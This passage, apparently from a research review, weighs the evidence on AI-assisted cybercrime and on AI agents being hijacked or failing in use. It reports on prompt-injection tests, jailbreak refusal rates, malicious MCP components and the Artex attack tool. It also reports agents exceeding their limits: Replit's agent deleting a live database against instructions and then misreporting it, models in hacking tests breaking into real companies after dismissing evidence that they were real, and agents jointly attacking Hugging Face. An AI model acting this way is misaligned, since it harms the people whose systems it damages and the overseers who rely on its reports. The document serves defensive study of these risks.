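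Neither the FBI's figures nor IBM's cover the other's main victims well. The FBI's figures measure companies' losses poorly. Its ransomware figures, for example, leave out lost business and repairs, and some companies report no loss amount. IBM's studies concern data breaches, so they leave out people such as a defrauded pensioner or a girl shown in a faked picture, and probably also a company that pays a fake executive but loses no records. They may also leave out incidents in which an agent deletes data without exposing it.

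The records suggest that misuse has done more harm to individuals so far, and survey estimates of sexualised deepfakes strengthen that case considerably. For organisations, the figures for attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems are so close that a different denominator or definition could reverse their order. A much better comparison would require surveying the same organisations, including those that have not had a breach, about how many agents they run, what those agents have damaged and what they have lost to people who used AI against them.

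## How much language models add to what attackers can do

Loss figures cannot show how much of the harm would have happened without AI. Judging that requires an estimate of uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. The most thorough study of ordinary cybercriminals found little uplift up to mid-2026. By the end of that year, government testers had watched two new models break into a well-protected network without human help.

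### A study of cybercrime forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what criminals tell each other about AI. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. That number overstates the interest in AI, because one post containing a word like "model" was enough to include a whole thread.

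Two of the researchers closely read 3,203 of these threads. They drew 600 at random, half of them from groups of threads on similar topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in plain words and a model writes it. About a fifth of these were irrelevant. Even so, this selection should have made AI look more important to hacking than it was, which strengthens the result that the researchers found little evidence of its importance.

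### Why novices gained little

Until late 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots without safeguards that they had supposedly adapted for crime. Forum users were curious, but they mostly asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, and hardly anyone described a success. The apparent developers of one product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". An earlier study that Hughes and colleagues cite found that 212 services selling jailbroken models ran on only eight underlying systems.

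Ordinary chatbots did not turn beginners into hackers. Someone who can't program can't tell which part of the model's code is broken, or ask for the right repair. Beginners also had better options than a mediocre new program from a chatbot, because working attack tools have circulated on hacking forums for years, and criminals rent out full services with customer support. Many newcomers also wanted the company and status of a hacking community, which a chatbot can't give them.

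People who could already program saved time, mostly on tasks that any programmer faces, such as looking up error messages. They lost some of that time checking the model's work. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new security flaw.

The researchers later extended their data to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 in the new sample. From January, forum users took up Claude for programming in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did at about the same time. Beginners kept complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. AI became the normal way for skilled users to work, but it didn't make them noticeably richer. People would announce that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complain that they couldn't make money from it. In one typical thread about personal finances, users mentioned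 topping up their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs.

### Spam, bots and romance fraud

AI made more difference to businesses that were already highly automated. Some forum users fill websites with AI-written text to attract search traffic and earn advertising money. Others run many fake social media accounts. Romance fraudsters use models to chat with more victims at once, or to produce pictures and voices that win the trust of a few. These schemes earn little per attempt, so even a small saving on each one can determine whether they are worth running.

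But every competitor can make the same saving. Forum users complained that potential victims had become wary of automated messages, and that some lonely people now preferred chatbots to fraudsters posing as girlfriends. Google's AI summaries were also taking visitors away from spam websites. Small schemes such as selling AI-written e-books often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. So more activity does not necessarily cause proportionally more harm. If a fraudster sends ten times as many messages but each is a fifth as likely to succeed, the number of victims only doubles.

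### Little interest in companies' AI systems

The study also weakens the case that agents are the larger risk. Hughes and colleagues found no discussion of practical ways to exploit the AI systems that businesses had installed, apart from some talk of vulnerable websites that their owners had built with AI. Forum users who mentioned hijacked company chatbots were mostly discussing the news. If prompt injection were already an easy way to make money, someone would probably be selling lessons in it. The researchers expect such a market to appear once businesses succeed in handing more of their work to agents.

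But the forums are open to anyone, and state hackers and closed gangs don't explain their methods there. Successful criminals may also keep quiet, and some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough usually creates a trade in tools and services, which they would have noticed. I find this convincing for ordinary fraud but much less so for state hackers, who have no reason to sell what they know.

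There is also evidence from outside the forums that criminals attack companies' AI systems. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report from the British security company Sophos, gives the example of Salesloft's chatbot, Drift. Attackers used the chatbot's access tokens, which work much like passwords, to get into companies' customer records at Salesforce. The lack of forum posts about such attacks is therefore weak evidence that companies' AI systems are safe.

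### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the most capable models can do when someone asks them to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest simulation so far.

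Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The network has no deliberately planted way in. Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on its Windows systems, and was told only to gain control of those used for research. The models formed theories about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built some of their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations.

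GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the one failure to an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra normally succeeds, but a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

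Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions.
- Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation.
- A badly configured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
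- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones.

The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these, because an intruder who needs 15 hours gives a security team plenty of time to notice. But AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

The Zero Energy result comes close to one part of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model can also reach that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. But the result does not measure uplift, because AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker. The uplift might be a few weeks of saved work for an expert team that could have broken in anyway, but it would be the whole break-in for someone who had no chance of doing it alone.

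### Who gains when a model finds security flaws

To use a flaw in a program, an attacker must find it and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed these two abilities separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

For exploits, the group combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Claude Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The interval excludes zero, so the lead looks real, but its size is uncertain.

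The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies Mythos Preview to help them secure their own software. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws that 21 major organisations recorded was 262% above the 2025 level. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. The developers of curl, a widely used program, had already checked it with other AI tools, and the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which ones were real and serious.

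That helps defenders considerably, since they otherwise spend much of their time checking false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, reported that the newest models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by early November large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel's developers had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

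But a fix protects only the people who install it, and news of a flaw also reaches attackers. Sophos describes attackers exploiting a flaw in a product from the software company Ivanti within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the deadline for federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws to three days, partly because of AI. A discovery that protects an organisation that updates its software overnight can therefore endanger one that takes a month. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders for now. He argued in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

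### How both bodies of evidence can be true

Hughes and colleagues studied how a broad group of petty criminals used the models they could get, whereas AISI studied what the best models could do with their safeguards off. The forum data also end in July 2026, almost two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the study can't have detected that model's effects.

Even with such a model, many of these criminals might gain little. A romance fraudster is limited by the need to find victims, keep accounts from being banned and move the money, not by an inability to break into hardened networks. Breaking into those networks matters far more to spies and ransomware gangs, the groups about which open forums contain the least information.

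In the spring, lack of expertise was another good explanation. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited early users to argue that results depended heavily on the people directing the models and checking their work. The Zero Energy result has weakened that explanation, because the Astra models needed no direction after receiving the goal. Someone must still choose a target and profit from the access, but many criminals already have those skills.

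Both findings therefore seem credible, but predictions based on only one of them seem doubtful. The forum study is good evidence that chatbots had not transformed everyday cybercrime by mid-2026, but the tests are also good evidence that this could change once attackers have similar models without safeguards.

### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

This appears to have begun to change. In August 2026, a Chinese security engineer published Artex, a free program that can turn any large language model into an automated hacking agent. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that criminals and states had used it against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors by mid-November. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with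 the program and removed it, but copies still circulate.

One victim was the European Commission, which detected an attack on October 22. Martin (2026) writes in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission had itself taken several services offline as a precaution. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly, and knew of no ransom demand. Politico reported that the attackers had used Artex. Outages also hit Microsoft 365, American banks and air traffic in the days around the FBI's warning, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting them with Artex.

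The FBI warned that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Hughes and colleagues found the opposite for chatbots. The difference may be partly because Artex supplies the method as well as the model, so users no longer have to know what to ask. However, the FBI was describing what the program makes possible, and did not establish how many of the attackers were novices.

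The NCSC's account is more restrained. The agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But the attackers used no new weaknesses, and the AI agents ran tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents are faster and cheaper than people, and they search more thoroughly. They are also noisy on a network, so defenders can easily detect them, at least until somebody designs a quieter one. The agency thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it has seen.

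The two agencies' accounts are compatible. A free program that packages ordinary skills greatly expands what a beginner can do. It gives experts few new abilities and mainly helps them work faster and attack more targets.

AI-assisted attacks can also increase without any increase in the total number of attacks. Suppose there are still 1,000 attacks a month, but attackers now use AI in 300 of them instead of 50. AI-assisted attacks have risen sixfold while the total has not changed, and the uplift is only whatever the attackers save or whatever extra damage they do. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, does expect the total to grow. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described Artex as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, under way since at least October. It is still unclear how much this has added to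 the damage.

### What security companies have seen

Security companies investigate attacks on their customers, so they can see some criminals who never post on a forum. In May 2026, Sophos discovered an attacker developing malware inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents, each with its own role, wrote the malicious programs and tested them against well-known security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and reported almost complete success in their notes, but the evidence did not fully support this. The same attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

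Sophos judged that the attacker's methods were familiar but that agents had cut weeks of work to days. This is a clearer case of uplift than most because investigators could see both the work and what the attacker did with it, but only because the attacker had left everything on a machine Sophos could examine. In many attacks AI leaves no visible trace, and Sophos suspects that criminals use it more often than any company can prove.

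Other companies report similar findings. Google's security company Mandiant reports that malware which contacts a language model while it runs is no longer only experimental. A group linked to Russian military intelligence has used it in real operations against Ukraine. In Mexico, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and an OpenAI model to write scripts for attacks on government organisations. Sophos still considers campaigns like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025 rare, and found no confirmation that fully autonomous attacks were happening on a large scale. Sophos made this assessment before the autumn's warnings about Artex.

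Hughes and colleagues warn that these companies, which earn money from fear of attacks, have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend. In August 2025, for example, the security company ESET reported discovering PromptLock, ransomware that relied on AI, but it later turned out to be most likely an academic demonstration. Sophos, to its credit, includes the correction. It also reports that many criminals remain sceptical of AI or fear that it will take their work, much as Hughes and colleagues found.

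### Phishing and fraud

Models can write fluent messages in almost any language, so one would expect them to help attackers most with phishing. Criminals now advertise bots that hold telephone conversations, and reviews attributed to buyers praise how human the bots sound. Those reviews also serve as advertising, and the sellers may have made them up.

Mandiant reports a shift from generic phishing to personal messages, written with language models, that build a relationship with the victim. In its 2026 figures, attackers first got in through voice phishing in 11% of cases and through email phishing in only 6%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made fraudulent email irresistible, or with IBM's finding that phishing is the most common way into a breached organisation. Mandiant counts intrusions and IBM surveys organisations that lost data, which may partly explain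 the difference between their findings. Neither figure separates messages written by a model from those written by a person, so neither measures how much AI adds.

A fraud that appears to involve AI can still depend on human labour, as it did in one British case that Sophos investigated. Fraudsters spent months giving the victim online "lessons" about a fake investment platform supposedly powered by AI, and the victim lost hundreds of thousands of pounds. The fraudsters used AI as bait, but a different person operated each of the friendly characters in the group chats, apparently from a script.

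### Whether safeguards reduce the risk

The forum evidence suggests that safeguards make crime harder, though they can't stop a determined criminal. By late 2024, forum users were complaining that jailbreaks for the main chatbots had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where an old jailbreak keeps working, but those models were slower and generally much worse, and they needed expensive equipment. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse hard enough to keep many schemes from growing.

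Sexualised deepfakes are the plainest example. In 2023, one forum user sold fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. Customers paid, which suggests that many of them couldn't easily make the pictures themselves. Grok removed that barrier in early 2026, when it began producing such images for its users. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking the prices of these services as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, since stronger safeguards should make the pictures more expensive.

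Safeguards against hacking have also improved. On a set of OpenAI's test jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average with Astra (1 / 0.085) and between two and three with Sol (1 / 0.41). In practice, an attacker could reuse one reliable jailbreak for many requests, which would make the task easier, but OpenAI's stricter limits on risky accounts would make it harder.

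However, criminals often want things from a model that a safeguard could not sensibly refuse. Spammers need ordinary articles for their websites, and fraudsters need ordinary code for their customer databases. A company that blocked such requests would lose most of its honest customers. This weakness matters less for hacking, where dangerous requests are easier to recognize, though a criminal can still pose as a security tester.

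Open-weight models are the firmest limit on what companies' safeguards can prevent. Artex works with any large language model, and the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks to such programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer access to commercial models through other people's accounts, so a company can cut them off when it finds them, but it can't cut off people who run an open-weight model themselves. Forum users once found these models too weak to be worth the trouble, but the NCSC now calls them capable. If someone publishes one that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy, criminals whom OpenAI's safeguards keep from using Astra will be able to use that model instead.

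## How often agents are hijacked or fail in use

Uplift concerns people who want a model's help to do harm, but agents can also do harm that their users never wanted. Researchers have published many ways to hijack agents, but most confirmed losses involved no attacker. In those cases, an agent deleted files or spent money while trying to do what its user had asked.

### How quickly agents are gaining tools

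An agent's tools determine what damage it can do, so a count of tools gives a rough idea of exposure. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for MCP between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then dropped duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had marked as a favourite, and used a language model to remove entries that were not real servers, which left 19,388.

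Stein then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Some read data, some analyse it, and "action" tools change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the rise came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser can make mistakes on any website where the user is logged in, not just in one application, as with a calendar tool.

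Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and counted every download as one use of each tool on the server, including tools no agent called. The figures also leave out connectors people switch on inside a chatbot, so they mostly show what developers are trying out. Even so, monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, and the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578.

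### Servers that anyone can use

Many MCP servers that run on the internet, instead of on the user's own machine, let anyone who finds their address use their tools. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems. Of the 7,973 that replied correctly, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication.

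The percentage probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One, however, belonged to an organisation that had connected its customer records to a server meant for internal use and had forgotten to require a login. Strangers could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses, though this doesn't show that a criminal took the data.

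Servers that require a login can be insecure too. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard way to let one service act for a user on another without the user's password. Every one had at least one flaw, and many of the flaws could leak data or let an attacker take over an account. But of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, the researchers could test only these 119 from start to finish, and the others may be better protected.

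*Exposed by Design* (2026), a smaller scan that found about 640 live servers in July 2026, reports an even higher proportion of problems. Its audit of 414 servers listed 380 under "authentication deficiencies", a label that may include weak logins as well as missing ones. Of 464 servers that the scan confirmed in one run, 193 had disappeared within three days. The share of servers without a login is a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because many servers are short-lived and a weekend experiment counts as much as a server holding a hospital's records.

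### What prompt-injection tests find

Researchers test how easily an agent can be hijacked by giving it a simulated job and planting instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo, a widely used test, plants them in the results returned by tools for office work, Slack, travel and banking. Researchers using it usually report how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack. InjecAgent also tests whether agents that use tools obey instructions hidden in outside content.

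Recent models can resist injection very well. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 pairings of a banking task with an injection, and neither model carried out a single attack, even without any added defence. Twenty pairings are too few to show that a model is safe, because a model that carried out 14% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of carrying out none of the 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Claude Fable 5 also completed none of the users' tasks when an injection was present, although it completed all of them otherwise, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the work would have succeeded.

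In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents instead of inventing attacks. They simulated each incident with the cause that the report blamed and, in nearly every case, again without it. If agents do the damage only when that cause is present, the report is probably right about the cause. The researchers built 108 replications and ran five models from four companies on each.

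The models repeated the reported damage in 18% to 33% of runs with the blamed cause, and in at most 1% of runs without it. The rates depended heavily on what had gone wrong:

| What went wrong | Lowest rate among the five models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed instructions in outside text | 0% | 28% |
| The agent trusted a malicious or altered component | 49% | 73% |
| The agent failed without any attacker | 20% | 31% |

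All five models did more damage without an attacker than when they faced injected text. But malicious components caused the most damage of all. When every kind of attack is counted, three of the five did more damage with an attacker than without one, though for two of them the difference was tiny.

Well-known injection attacks have mostly stopped working on newer models. Twelve of the replications rebuilt published attacks on commercial products, and only 2 of 180 runs (1.1%) ended in harm. The injected text reached the model in only about two-thirds of the runs that Wang and colleagues logged, so the rate when the text gets through is probably closer to 1.7%. Five of the eight attacks that the researchers retried still worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, so a company that hasn't updated its model may be much less safe.

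### Why a test result is not a rate of harm

All of these tests measure what a model does once it meets a hazard. To estimate how often agents cause harm, one also needs to know how often they meet one. The number of harmful runs is roughly

n × h × q

where n is the number of runs, h is the share in which the agent meets a hazard, and q is the share of those in which it does damage. Tests measure q. The p in the earlier formula, H = N × p × s, is h × q.

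Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete a million tasks. If one task in 100,000 involves an injection and the agents obey 2% of them, there are 10 injections and 0.2 harmful runs. If one task in 1,000 involves an ordinary trap, such as a test folder that is really connected to live data, and the agents fall into 25% of them, there are 1,000 traps and 250 harmful runs. The agents are about twelve times as likely to fall into a trap they meet as to obey an injection they meet, but most of the difference in harmful runs comes from traps being 100 times as common.

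Good figures for the hijacking rate, h, are hard to find, and the rate may change. Accidents probably become more common only as people give agents more work, whereas an attacker who discovers a reliable injection can plant it on thousands of pages in a day. A low hijacking rate this year is therefore less reassuring than a low accident rate would be.

The value of q also depends on how a researcher counts failures. In another experiment, Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, usually five times each, and recorded a failure if a model attempted the dangerous action in any run. Claude Opus 4.8 failed half of the scenarios by this standard. A model that attempted the action in 13% of runs would also fail about half of the scenarios if each were run five times (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Kodathala rightly describes the result as a worst-case indicator, not a probability per run.

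### Hijacked agents outside the laboratory

Wang and colleagues also compared what researchers demonstrate with what happens to real users. They collected 253 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and kept 199 that they could verify and in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. The harm happened in ordinary use in 72 of these, of which 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Among 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 76 were prompt injections.

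EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, is one of these demonstrations and has no known victims. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the leak with any of the models they tried, and Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the injected request as an attack. The researchers caution that a failed replication doesn't disprove a report, since reports often leave out product details.

One victim of prompt injection was the AI vendor mentioned earlier, whose testing system gave a criminal the vendor's keys to several companies' models. About 13 organisations in IBM's 2025 study also said they had lost data through prompt injection. Wang and colleagues' count of two is therefore probably too low, even as a count of the cases people have noticed.

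The number of known victims may also be low because an owner might never notice that someone has copied a database, though they would soon notice if it were deleted. On the other hand, the many published demonstrations may have kept the actual number down by letting companies fix the flaws before criminals used them.

The proportion of attacks also depends on which cases a catalogue includes. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, attacks slightly outnumber accidents among the harmful records in which a generative system acted. But some of those attackers were using their own agents, and Wang and colleagues exclude incidents with a malicious owner. They also exclude harm that didn't follow from an agent's choice, which could remove some cases involving malicious packages. Accidents cause a large part of the known harm in both catalogues, but attacks are rare only in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

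### Malicious components

The best-known malicious connector is postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email. According to Kodathala, its maker published 15 clean releases, in which a careful user would have found nothing wrong, before adding code that stole users' email. The victims were people who sent messages through the altered version, and probably the people they wrote to.

Attackers have also uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, a public directory for the personal-assistant agent OpenClaw. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a new task. Malicious skills put the OpenClaw users who install them at risk, so the number uploaded would not show how many people were harmed.

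Kodathala also cites about 47,000 downloads of the compromised versions of the LiteLLM package in the three hours they were available. The number of victims could be far smaller, because one company's systems may download the same package many times.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily help here. In Wang and colleagues' replications, GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer all three times. The user had asked for the skill, so following its setup instructions was the normal way to do the job. GPT-5.6-sol rarely followed injected text but did damage in 73% of runs with a bad component, the highest rate of the five models.

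A simple safeguard helped in a replication involving a tool that changes after the user approves it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the software stored only the tool's name, and in none when it also checked whether the tool's description had changed.

### Failures without an attacker

The Replit incident of July 2025 is still the standard example of an agent causing harm without an attack. SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was using Replit's coding agent to build an app. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted SaaStr's live database and then misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

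Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case with a test program that, unknown to the agent, used the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work wiped the records. The five models wiped the records in about half of the runs, but never when the tests had a temporary database. In three runs each, the commercial coding agents Codex and Claude Code asked for permission and deleted nothing.

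In other cases too, the person or organisation that trusted the agent bore the loss. Claude Code removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. An OpenClaw assistant that had been told only to suggest which emails to delete lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails. An agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet made a transfer worth $441,000.

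The agents usually seemed unaware of the danger. Wang and colleagues had a model review 164 harmful runs by two of the five models, and the agent never named the hazard before acting. In 64 of those runs, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard but didn't connect it with what it was about to do.

Some reports wrongly attribute failures to agents. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Wang and colleagues corrected details in 76 of their 253 records and found 2 that contradicted their sources.

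Wang and colleagues counted 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 between January and October 2026. Over the same periods, incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Both counts grew far more slowly than downloads of MCP servers, which increased about 175-fold in just over a year. Downloads don't measure use and the periods don't match, so the comparison doesn't establish that agents have become safer per use. But it also doesn't support the idea that known harm is growing faster than the number of agents.

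### Tests that reached real companies

Some of the most serious cases of 2026 happened during safety testing. AI companies measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, which builds such exercises, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google mistakenly had access to the real internet.

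Google's cases date from May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Meta gave its account in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. For Claude, the main sources are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the longer alignment assessment it published in September.

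| Model | Who was affected | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took login details and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems, including a security company | Published a malicious package, then used stolen login details to enter the security company's database |
| An internal Anthropic research model | One company | Broke into an application after scanning about 9,000 targets |
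| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Meta's Muse Spark | One company | Exploited a security flaw |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies | Guessed a password in one case and used login details found in public in two |

Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Anthropic's research model also stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise and continued.

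These cases fit the definition of a no-adversary failure because the testers meant no harm to the companies. They differ from ordinary accidents because the testers had asked for an attack and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, also notes that the cases at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI arose in internal evaluations, not in products customers were using.

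Failure rates for agents are rarely available, but Anthropic's first review provides one. It covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six that broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The review missed some runs, so the fourth incident came to light only in August. The rate is also a poor guide to office assistants, because they aren't asked to break into systems.

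The cases support the suspicion that some harm goes unnoticed. Neither of the first two affected organisations had detected the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them. They learned of it only because Anthropic had kept records and searched them.

### Whether the models or the testers were at fault

Anthropic at first thought these were mainly operational failures. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably assume that what they found was part of the simulation. In September it instead called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had dismissed strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

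The evidence came partly from rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record after editing what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when it saw unambiguous proof. In a simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

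Two other incidents are harder to blame on a misconfigured test. In one, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the other, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but one reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

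The victim in OpenAI's case was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wang and colleagues summarise an investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluator. Agents with an impossible task had set up a message board to ask each other for help. About 1,200 agents used it, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached internal datasets and login details, although no person had told them to attack. This is the strongest evidence so far that agents can do serious damage without a human attacker, but it comes from very capable models in a hacking test.

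### What limits on permissions prevent

In Wang and colleagues' replications, harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This is a good reason to change what agents can access instead of waiting for a better model.

The eleven documented agent failures that Kodathala analyses come from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks testing the weaknesses of agents with email, files and a memory. They are demonstrations rather than a sample of real losses. Kodathala classifies seven of them as failures of identity or authorisation, which seems to support the same conclusion, but the classification is Kodathala's own, in a paper that introduces a program for preventing such failures.

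That program, a gateway, sits between the agent and its tools. Before each action, it checks who sent the latest genuine message and whether that person is allowed to take that action, using rules that the agent cannot read or change. Kodathala ran the seven cases on six models. The models attempted the dangerous action in six of the 42 combinations, and the gateway blocked all six attempts.

An identity check would not have protected SaaStr's database, because the agent was working for the right person. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway doesn't stop owners from causing damage through actions they are allowed to take. Of the 72 cases of harm in ordinary use, Wang and colleagues attribute 23 to an action on the wrong target and 21 to a powerful action that lacked a limit or an approval step. Together these are 61% of the cases, close to Kodathala's seven in eleven, but they need a different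 remedy. The owner has to keep live data out of the agent's reach or require approval for deletions.

Wang and colleagues tested several defences, including versions of the attack or mistake designed to get around them. Adding up the five models' results gives these totals:

| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs with a version designed to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
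| Limits on tools, such as spending caps and narrower credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The rows cover different incidents, so small differences between them mean little. Limits on tools clearly helped, but they often failed when they checked only the form of an action. For example, a rule that blocks one file path doesn't protect data that is also available at another.

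### What the limits cost

Requiring user approval reduced task completion more than any other defence. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, but a real person who has already approved many harmless actions may well approve a harmful one too.

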